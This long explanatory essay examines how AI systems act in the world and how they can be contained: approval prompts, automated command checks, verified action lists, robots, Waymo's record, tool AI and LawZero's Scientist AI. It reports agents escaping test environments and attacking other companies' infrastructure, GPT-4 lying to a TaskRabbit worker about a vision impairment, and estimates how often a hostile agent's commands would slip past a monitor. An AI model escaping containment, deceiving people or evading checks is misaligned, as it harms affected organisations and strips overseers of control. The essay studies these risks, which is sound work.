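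Help Net Security reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. Some training of its newest models stopped for two weeks. California sued in November over what the state says were at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

### Asking a person before each action

One way to narrow an agent's output channel is to treat its commands as suggestions that take effect only if a person approves them. AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* describes the original arrangement, in which the agent could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file or run a command.

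Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the rate at which users approve permission requests at 93 percent in March, and the company reported 97 percent in August. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. To find out whether users were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

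The testers might have been more careful with their own files than they were in somebody else's test environment. But approval is even less likely to work with ordinary users. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval requests switched off, and almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

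People become more willing to let an agent act without step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, summarized by the website jc-aiwiki, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. This suits a long task with reversible steps, but Yue's emails were disappearing too fast for her to reach the keyboard and intervene in time.

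Irreversible actions are uncommon. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate as 0.8 percent of actions. If each action independently carried that risk, an agent taking 200 actions would have an 80 percent chance of taking at least one that was irreversible.

There are also too many requests. At OpenAI in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If each agent asked for approval every two minutes and each request took 20 seconds to read, researchers would spend an average of 7.6 hours a day reading requests.

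Reviewing finished work takes fewer decisions, but attention appears to fade there too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while writing 22 percent fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the increase. Yu and colleagues could not settle this without a direct measure of code quality, but they think habit is the better explanation because the reviewers who approved more also commented less.

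People review an agent's plans more closely than its individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of single commands. Asking for approval once, for the whole plan, therefore makes better use of a person's attention, although the agent still chooses how to describe the plan and may depart from it later. The agent can also influence which option a person chooses. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical problem with Claude Code. In 86 percent of cases, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Because that option was assigned at random, the analysts' own preferences cannot explain such high agreement.

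Anthropic has mostly replaced the person with a second AI system that blocks actions that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have added very little. Company users who adopted the automated check also complete about 25 percent more code changes, though keen adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

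This is a good reason to prefer the automated check to a tired person, but a weaker reason to rely on it to contain a hostile system. If an agent tried ten dangerous commands and the check had an independent 89 percent chance of catching each one, at least one would get through 69 percent of the time. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A verified list of permitted actions

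Developers can also leave out the dangerous action. If Yue's agent had been given commands to read emails and write suggestions but none to delete emails, it could have forgotten her instruction without doing any harm.

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove that such a restriction holds. The program surrounding an agent accepts a fixed set of action types, each with its own details, such as "read a file" with the file's location. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a small program for building agents, with four action types. Their rules allow the agent to read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

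The proof assumes nothing about the AI. It treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions, and asks whether the program around it obeys the rules whatever arrives. Each rule is a condition on one step:

Π(s, a, e, s′)

Here s is the state of the program before the step, a is the action the AI requests, e is the effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the program rejects a request, e is "no effect". Moon and Varshney compare the real program with a simpler model of it and prove four things:

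1. The program and the model start in matching states.
2. From any matching states, and for any action, whatever the program does has a counterpart in the model that leaves them in matching states again.
3. The model obeys its rules at every step, for every possible sequence of actions.
4. Whenever a step in the model obeys the rules, so does the matching step in the program.

The first two points mean that the program and the model stay matched for as long as they run, and the other two then guarantee that the program never breaks a rule. The proof checker Dafny confirmed each part in under three seconds. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs.

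As with a program limited to a finite list of answers, nobody has to examine the AI itself. Moon and Varshney extend this approach to actions. A rule can depend on the current state, and therefore on what has already happened. For example, a rule could forbid an agent from sending email after the agent has opened a confidential file.

For some jobs, restricting what an agent can do puts a firm limit on the damage. Suppose an agent can make one payment a day, of up to £500, to any of 20 approved suppliers. Even if it is hostile and brilliant, it cannot pay out more than £15,000 in a 30-day month, or pay anyone else. The company can work this out without knowing how the model was trained.

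The guarantee covers only effects that pass through the list. Moon and Varshney exclude signals in timing, hardware faults, and bugs in the underlying operating system, and they recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. Sandboxes have flaws too, and one recently disclosed weakness in Linux had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. The Hugging Face agents communicated through a side effect of a permitted service, and a verified list would have stopped them only if whoever wrote the rules had thought to cover that side effect.

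The rules may also cover less than they appear to. In one of Moon and Varshney's trials, the AI writing the specification did not connect a rule to the activity it was supposed to govern. A rule that "every file on the record is in the approved folder" is true if the program never records any files. The proof succeeded, and the specification passed three separate quality checks.

The proof does not cover what the agent says. If the list includes sending messages to a colleague, the rules can set who receives them and how many go out, but cannot ensure that they are honest. All the difficulties with persuasive text apply to these messages too.

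The guarantee's strength depends most on how narrow the actions are. A single action that runs any command the agent writes makes the proof nearly useless, because the program can follow its rules perfectly while the command does anything the computer allows. An invoicing agent can work without such an action, but a coding agent mostly cannot, because it has to run the code it writes to find out whether it works.

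## Robots and other physical actuators

An agent can also send commands to an actuator, a device such as a motor, valve or heater that turns a signal into motion or another physical effect. The loop is much the same as a software agent's, except that a command causes a physical change and the agent observes the result through cameras and joint sensors.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many current robots run a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands. *RobotWorld* (2026) names RT-2, OpenVLA and π₀ as examples. Engineers often train such a model on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. For *LTM* (2026), researchers recorded 200 demonstrations, about two hours, of a humanoid putting up to four objects into a bag. In tests, the robot's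 arms received a new command 20 times per second.

A large language model can take several seconds over one decision, which is far too slow to control a robot's movements directly. Developers therefore often use one model to plan and another, the motor model, to move the robot. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's planner, which treats the motor model as one of its tools. Asked to tidy a table, the planner picks the first step, hands it to the motor model, monitors the video and decides when to start the next one. It can plan the next step while the arms are still moving.

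Judging when a step is finished is difficult. DeepMind divided tasks into five stages and asked the planner which stage a video frame came from. It was right 57.4 percent of the time. It did better at finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee flows at 50 millilitres per second, an error of that size would leave nearly 50 millilitres too much or too little in the cup.

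*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested how closely a planner should supervise a robot's movements. It paired GPT-6 Astra, the model from the physics test, with a smaller motor model on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks. The motor model alone succeeded 7 percent of the time, and it did no better when Astra set the goals without checking the movements. When Astra could change or reject each movement before it happened, success rose to 24 percent. When Astra reviewed four movements at a time, the success rate was 26 percent and Astra used about a third as much text.

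Astra could also control the simulated robot without the motor model. It succeeded in 16 percent of cases when it specified where the hand should go, but in only 10 percent when it had more detailed control and had to set the angle of every joint.

### Task results in 2026

DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics models appeared in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that by July 2026 a new version could control an entire humanoid, including a five-fingered hand that ties knots. A smaller version could learn to use an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster.

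DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, compares it with an earlier model on individual tasks. The success rate rose from 0 to 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The same model controlled a humanoid on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. DeepMind reported a 96 percent success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If a car needed ten brackets and the robot got each one right 96 percent of the time, about a third of the cars would have at least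 one mistake.

Astra had no special training for robots, yet the same model operated eight real ones, from single arms to a humanoid. These are some of the results:

| Task | Successes |
| --- | --- |
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Humanoid picking up and dropping objects at a table | 2 of 3 |
| Folding cloth with one type of arm | 2 of 4 |
| Finding its way and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
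| Inserting a plug, on three types of arm | 0 of 11 |

There were so few trials that even 17 successes out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 73 percent. People also contributed more than the table shows. One pair of robotic hands failed all three grasps, then succeeded three times out of three after a person wrote scripts for closing the fingers. But Astra also found a useful method that demonstrations rarely contain. When the camera on the arm putting a flower into a vase did not show the vase's mouth, Astra moved the other arm so that its camera did.

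The clearest comparison with people comes from an older study, *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), in which language models steered an office robot through parts of a household delivery task. The best model scored 40 percent, and people averaged 95 percent. According to a LessWrong post, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the people sat at a computer and steered the robot in the same way as the models, so the models' lower scores were not due to a worse robot. Those models are now more than a year old, and robotics has advanced quickly. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes 15 household challenges that their designer expected to take years. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter.

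### What a body adds, and what limits it

A robot body lets an AI apply force without anyone's help. The AI can do manual work, but it can also injure people, for example by crushing a hand. It doesn't have to persuade anyone first, so limits on persuasive text don't protect against such injuries.

A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than most mistakes on a computer, where a backup can restore a deleted file. In the Astra trials, giving the model ten times the usual number of steps in simulation roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo, because it could notice its mistakes and try again. It could not do this on real robots, where a gripper that touched the table while folding thin cloth triggered a protective stop, which ended the attempt. An overheated torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers.

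The world also keeps changing while a model thinks. The researchers built a simulated apartment whose clock did not pause, and asked Astra to cook an egg. It correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 more seconds and the egg charred. In another run, it left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to a table. These accidents were minor, but a model could make the same kind of mistake with a gas valve.

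The slowness that ruins the egg also gives people time to intervene. On the real humanoid, one attempt at handling an object took over an hour, and Astra spent about 90 percent of it deliberating. An operator held an emergency stop throughout. People will have less time to intervene as models get faster, and increasing speed is a main aim of current development. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, already lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a robotics model that Google released on November 17 and describes as faster.

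Some limits will last longer. A robot can only be in one place at a time and has to travel to reach another. Copying a model onto a thousand computers takes little time, but somebody has to build and deliver a thousand robots. Robots also need charging and repairs, and people can see them. Anyone who can reach a robot's power switch can turn it off, but they may have to go there in person. DeepMind's smaller model, for example, runs on the robot itself without an internet connection, so disconnecting the network would not stop it.

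Turning off a robot's power isn't always safe. A factory arm can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid carrying boiling water may fall over.

### Tests of physical safety

To avoid causing harm, a robot first has to recognize danger. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues ask whether models understand everyday facts about physical safety, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand hot coffee to a child. A model that answers questions about these facts correctly may still fail to notice a child while controlling a robot that is carrying hot coffee.

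DeepMind therefore also tests what its planner does during a task. One benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe requests, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Factories have long used simpler equipment for this purpose, such as a light beam that cuts the power when someone crosses it. The beam can't identify a child or a cup of coffee, but it works even if the model makes a mistake.

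Other tests check whether people can talk a robot into doing harm. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source collection of unsafe requests that look like routine work. DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of such attempts, up from 82 percent for ER 2. News reports disagree about whether the 99.5 percent figure comes from the new benchmark. Either way, the figure is for Argon, a general-purpose model, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

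If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about four tries for a better-than-even chance against a model that resists 82 percent of attempts, and 139 against one that resists 99.5 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures. Still, the robot's owner has much more opportunity to notice 139 suspicious requests than four.

All these tests measure whether a model follows safety rules when it makes mistakes or meets a malicious user. None of them would reveal a misaligned model that behaved well during the test. A speed limit or a weak motor also protects against such a model. For example, a robot that can lift only half a kilogram cannot throw a person down the stairs, whatever its model outputs.

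### Physical work without a body

An AI can also act in the physical world by getting people to do things for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers who later founded METR tested whether it could get help from a stranger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website on its behalf, so the model did not act independently. The puzzle was on a screen, but TaskRabbit workers also do physical jobs, such as assembling furniture and making deliveries.

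Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, has also had language models operate vending machines, as lukaspetersson notes in *Our LLM-controlled office robot can't pass butter*. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes one such trial, in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claude ordered a batch of the cubes and sold many at a loss. Claude ran the shop poorly, but it got physical goods into the office just by writing text.

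Automated laboratories need even less human help. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a machine that measures and mixes liquids. Given a goal in ordinary language, the system looked up how to carry out two well-known reactions, wrote the machine's program and corrected its own error after reading the manual. The reactions produced the intended substances. People moved the plates between machines but made none of the decisions.

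AI control of laboratories had grown considerably by February 2026, when OpenAI reported connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, using the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of the protein fell by 40 percent. The laboratory pipetted the mixtures faster than a humanoid robot could have, though people still supplied and loaded the chemicals.

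The AI system in Utah that prescribes acne creams also has physical effects without a robot body, because a pharmacist hands over the cream and a patient puts it on.

In each case, people agreed to let the AI have these effects and could have refused. A worker can turn down a strange job, and a supplier can ask who is buying. These checks work best when one person sees the whole plan. If an AI orders parts from five suppliers and pays someone else to assemble them, each of them may see only an innocent request. A robot's owner can at least watch everything the robot does.

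### The order of the range

The LessWrong commenter put the robot body at the far end of the range, which makes sense if each step includes all the earlier ones, as it often does in current robots. ER 2 can search the web and call any other function a developer gives it, so a robot that uses it has text and tools as well as arms. To find out what the body adds, we have to compare a robot that has no network connection with a software agent without a body.

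A robot can injure someone in the same room, while a software agent with a network connection can reach computers in many countries at once. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face remotely. A network connection would help an AI more than a robot body would with theft, fraud or copying itself. But it is little use for tasks such as moving a patient from a bed to a chair, unless it connects the AI to a robot or a willing person.

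A humanoid robot and a software agent can also partly replace each other. The robot could type on an unlocked computer, and the agent, if it had money, could hire someone to carry a box. So neither can simply do more than the other, and no single ranking of the two is right for every purpose.

Bandwidth alone does not determine how output channels should be ranked either. Suppose a robot has 14 arm joints, each with 1,000 possible positions, and receives 20 commands per second. Its channel could carry about 2,800 bits per second. A 300-word reply with words chosen freely from a 50,000-word dictionary carries about 4,700 bits, which the robot's channel could carry in under two seconds. But most possible commands would only make the arms jerk about, and two seconds of useful movement might lift one cup, while the reply could contain a working computer program.

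### Waymo's driverless cars

A driverless car is a robot that weighs about two tonnes and moves at speed among people. Crash data from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, suggest that such a wide output channel is not always less safe. The company's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports an even larger reduction for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

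An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco.

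The exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The record is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles would produce only about three, too few for a precise comparison. But Waymo's cars would be no safer than people at avoiding injuries only if the estimate of 1,026 crashes were more than five times too high, which seems very unlikely given the independent study.

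This is partly because the task is narrow. The car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, but a passenger can't ask it to fetch something from a burning building. Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can test them on the same streets for years before removing the human driver. A household robot would encounter different furniture in every home and could receive almost any request.

Waymo has also done far more testing. Its analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles, while the Astra researchers' best result rests on 18 attempts. At a rate of one injury crash per million miles, a company that drove ten million miles would see only about ten crashes, and a robot maker with a few hundred trials cannot measure a rate that low.

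A car on a city street can also respond to many problems by slowing down or pulling over. This usually gives people time to help, although a stopped car can block an ambulance. Stopping on a freeway is much more dangerous because the traffic behind is moving fast.

Events in November 2026 fit this explanation. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

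The cars had the same actuators on the freeway as in the city, but the range of situations they met and how easily they could stop were different. These two factors therefore seem to matter more here than the width of the output channel. One episode without injuries is weak evidence, though, and nobody has measured how much the narrow task, the testing and the ability to stop each contribute to the safety record. The three are hard to separate because a narrow task is also easier to test.

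Waymo's safety record covers driving mistakes. Nothing suggests that its software has aims of its own, so the record provides little evidence about how safely a misaligned system would drive. Such a system could be more dangerous in a fleet than in a single robot, because thousands of cars running the same software could fail in the same way on the same day.

The cars' narrow task made it easy for California to intervene. Officials could bar all of Waymo's cars from freeways at once, and a week later the company was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A similar rule would be much harder to write for a household robot, because the grip that lifts a kettle to make tea can also tip it over someone's hand.

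## Whether question-answering systems can compete with agents

A robot that makes tea saves its owner more work than a program that explains how to make it. If most jobs are like this, companies that restrict their AI to answering questions will lose customers to companies that let it act, even if the restricted systems are safer. The essayist Gwern Branwen predicts this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents will beat "tool AIs", which only give people information, because acting makes a system more useful and better at learning.

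### The cost of waiting for a person

People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and people who ask which shares to buy want to make money. An agent can deliver the result, while a tool leaves the rest of the work to a person, who is often the slowest part of the process. As the AI improves, removing that person speeds up the process by a larger factor. Suppose an insurer's AI spends five minutes on each claim and a clerk then spends five minutes reviewing it. Removing the clerk doubles the speed. If a better AI needs only 30 seconds, removing the clerk cuts the time per claim from five and a half minutes to half a minute, which is 11 times as fast.

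The person may also contribute less over time. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, players mostly picked from the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

Developers of language models have since done much of what Gwern expected, giving their models more tools and then letting them take more actions without a person's approval. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes an older prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, and concludes that the prediction "has not borne out".

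Some forum writers extend the argument to an owner with no competitors. An oracle that answers only yes or no would be more useful to its owner if it could write a sentence, then hold a conversation, then control a few actuators. Each change brings an obvious benefit and seems to add only a little risk, so the owner may end up with an agent without deciding to build one.

Competition has not removed every limit, though. Trading firms stopped having a person approve each order, but their programs can still only buy and sell. Gwern's argument explains the pressure to remove the person better than it explains pressure to widen the output channel. Limits also last when someone outside the competition enforces them. The acne system in Utah would be more useful to some patients if it could prescribe tablets, but the state does not allow this.

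### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to find out. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which an alloy cracks. It needs about a thousand tests if it has to fix them all in advance, but only ten if it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, because each test can then halve the remaining range.

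For some tasks, a fixed set of data may contain almost nothing useful. A robot arm that moves at random rarely grips an object, so a recording of random movements contains few successes to learn from. An agent can try a movement, keep what nearly worked and improve on it. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It learned to play at a professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

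Language models are mixed evidence for Gwern's argument. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explains that they get most of their knowledge about the world by imitating what people have written. Learning from this fixed data got them much further than the argument would suggest. But developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make models better at reasoning, using tools and pleasing the people who rate them.

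Much of this trial and error needs no channel to the outside world. AlphaGo's practice games affected only a simulated board, and a model can practise proofs with a proof checker. Developers could therefore let a system act during training and then restrict it to answering questions. The learning argument does not show that the finished system needs a wide channel.

It does raise a different concern, that such a system may have learned to pursue goals. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. A question-answering system with goals of its own is the kind of oracle that boxes are meant to contain.

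### Safe but useless

Another page of the supplement, *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, argues that developers won't keep the AI in a box and that it wouldn't work if they did.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could contain an AI perfectly by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but the AI would then be useless. In their example, the AI may instead talk to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build technology that no human could have invented. Alice will have to do many things that she does not fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her even if it never persuades her to break a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that containment stops being safe as soon as the AI can affect the world enough to be useful.

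This argument is strong for inventions that nobody can check, but too sweeping as a claim about all useful work. The payment agent described earlier is useful to a company, and its limits cap the company's possible losses. Mathematicians could also have learned from a proof checker's single bit that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But neither example meets Yudkowsky's standard of being able to change the course of larger events.

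The prediction that developers won't use a box has held up well. Companies now routinely connect advanced AIs to the internet because customers pay for agents that can read their email and search the web. Sceptics used to say that nobody would be foolish enough to do this. Even when OpenAI tried to isolate its agents in the July 2026 hacking test, hundreds of them joined an attack on another company.

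### Tool AI and AI services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tool AI in 2012. He was criticizing the institute that later became MIRI, which he thought had neglected the possibility. Gwern quotes him at length. Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that begin with the same step and differ in the next:

1. Both calculate which action would best achieve some measure, based on the available data.
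2. The tool displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives. The agent carries out the action.

Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky argued that such a program would not trick anybody, since nothing in it rewards getting the driver to follow the route. He expected advanced AI to work this way by default, because programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the action.

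That separation still exists in today's agents, since removing the program that carries out a model's commands turns the agent back into an adviser. Karnofsky's claim about motives has held up less well. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, so a model's reward depends on how its answers affect the reader. Bengio blames this training for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

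A tool that gives honest advice can also become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool can recommend this without any desire for power, and a manager who wants the job done well may agree.

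Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers an alternative in which AI develops as a large collection of services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some help develop new services. Together they could do superhuman work without any one system pursuing a long-term goal of its own. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agents.

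So far, general models have done better in the market than narrow ones. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved physics problems and steered robots. But people mostly give these models tasks with a definite end, and robot makers often pair a general planner with a specialized model for movement, which is closer to what Drexler described.

### Removing goals instead of channels

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities without trying to change anything. They suggested that it could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and assist research on building smarter AI safely. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

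*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A narrow output channel limits affordances. The Scientist AI design also limits them, but its distinctive aim is a very intelligent system with no goals, which would have no reason to use its affordances toward any particular outcome.

Bengio differs here from both Gwern and the designers of boxes. A box limits the damage a hostile system can do, but it also limits the system's useful work. If developers could remove the system's goals instead, they could let it give long and detailed answers. But if they tried and failed, a wide output channel would offer no protection. Even a system without goals could get people killed by mistake, for example by wrongly predicting that a bridge will hold.

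### Training a predictor without goals

The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train it.

The training data must distinguish facts from claims. Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people with goals, and can pick up those goals by imitation. LawZero would therefore convert most text into records of who said what. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date, which is true even though the Earth is round. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running code would enter the data as facts. For every recorded claim, the Predictor must also consider that the person may have made it because it is true.

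Suppose 80 percent of bridges like a certain one are safe. The company that built it announces that it is safe, which companies do for 99 percent of safe bridges and 90 percent of unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bridge is safe is now:

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 81%

The announcement adds only one percentage point, because the company would probably have made it anyway. If the bridge then passes an inspection that 95 percent of safe bridges and 10 percent of unsafe ones pass, the probability rises to about 98 percent. The Predictor's target is the answer this rule gives when applied to all the data.

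Training must also ignore the consequences of the Predictor's answers, a requirement called consequence-invariance. Otherwise, the Predictor could learn to make its own predictions come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil. To avoid rewarding this, developers train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. They may not reward it for results in the world, or even choose between two versions based on which forecast better in use. They can add new observations to the data for a later training run.

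Bengio and colleagues illustrate what full consequence-invariance would rule out. In their example, forecasts nudge a marker left or right along a line that is symmetrical about 0. If the Predictor pushes the marker right when it is at +1, it must push it equally hard to the left at −1. It therefore can't steer the marker to +3 from everywhere, because that would require pushing right at both +1 and −1. It could still steer the marker to 0, because pushing toward 0 from both sides is symmetrical. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real situation has.

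The Predictor still has to account for the effects that forecasts can have on the world. A separate program can query it about what would happen if the program published each possible forecast. In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would all prove accurate. The program would choose among them by a written rule that people could inspect, such as preferring the least harmful forecast.

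This design gives up the kind of learning Gwern values most, in which a system acts and learns from the results. The 2025 proposal partly makes up for this, because a system that estimates its own uncertainty can work out which experiment would reveal the most. The laboratory testing an alloy could still find the cracking temperature in ten steps. Scientist AI would be at a greater disadvantage in learning skills that take millions of attempts, such as controlling a robot's hand.

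### How likely training is to go wrong

A network could still acquire dangerous behaviour by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If we group randomly initialized networks by how well they match the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For example, if R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion.

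The proof is short, but it is hard to show that C and R are small because nobody can calculate either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm would require it to miss danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of networks made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

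Assuming that the errors are independent is very generous. A network that misclassifies one kind of flattery as kindness could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The theorem does not need independence, and Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, but without independence there is much less reason to think that R is so small. They propose a test in which researchers train many networks and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the argument, although finding none would not prove it.

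LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Even if that is right, an accurate predictor might be much less useful than an agent. Nobody has been able to compare the two, because LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working product. LawZero plans to demonstrate one in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero started with $40 million from donors, and in July it announced that Nvidia would donate computing resources (LawZero, 2026).

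### Checking an agent's actions

LawZero's first product is supposed to work alongside agents, which avoids much of the competition problem. An agent does the work, and the Predictor estimates whether each proposed action would cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch.

The program around the Predictor compares the probability of a harmful event H if the action goes ahead with its probability if it doesn't. It blocks the action if:

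log-odds(H with the action) − log-odds(H without it) ≥ α

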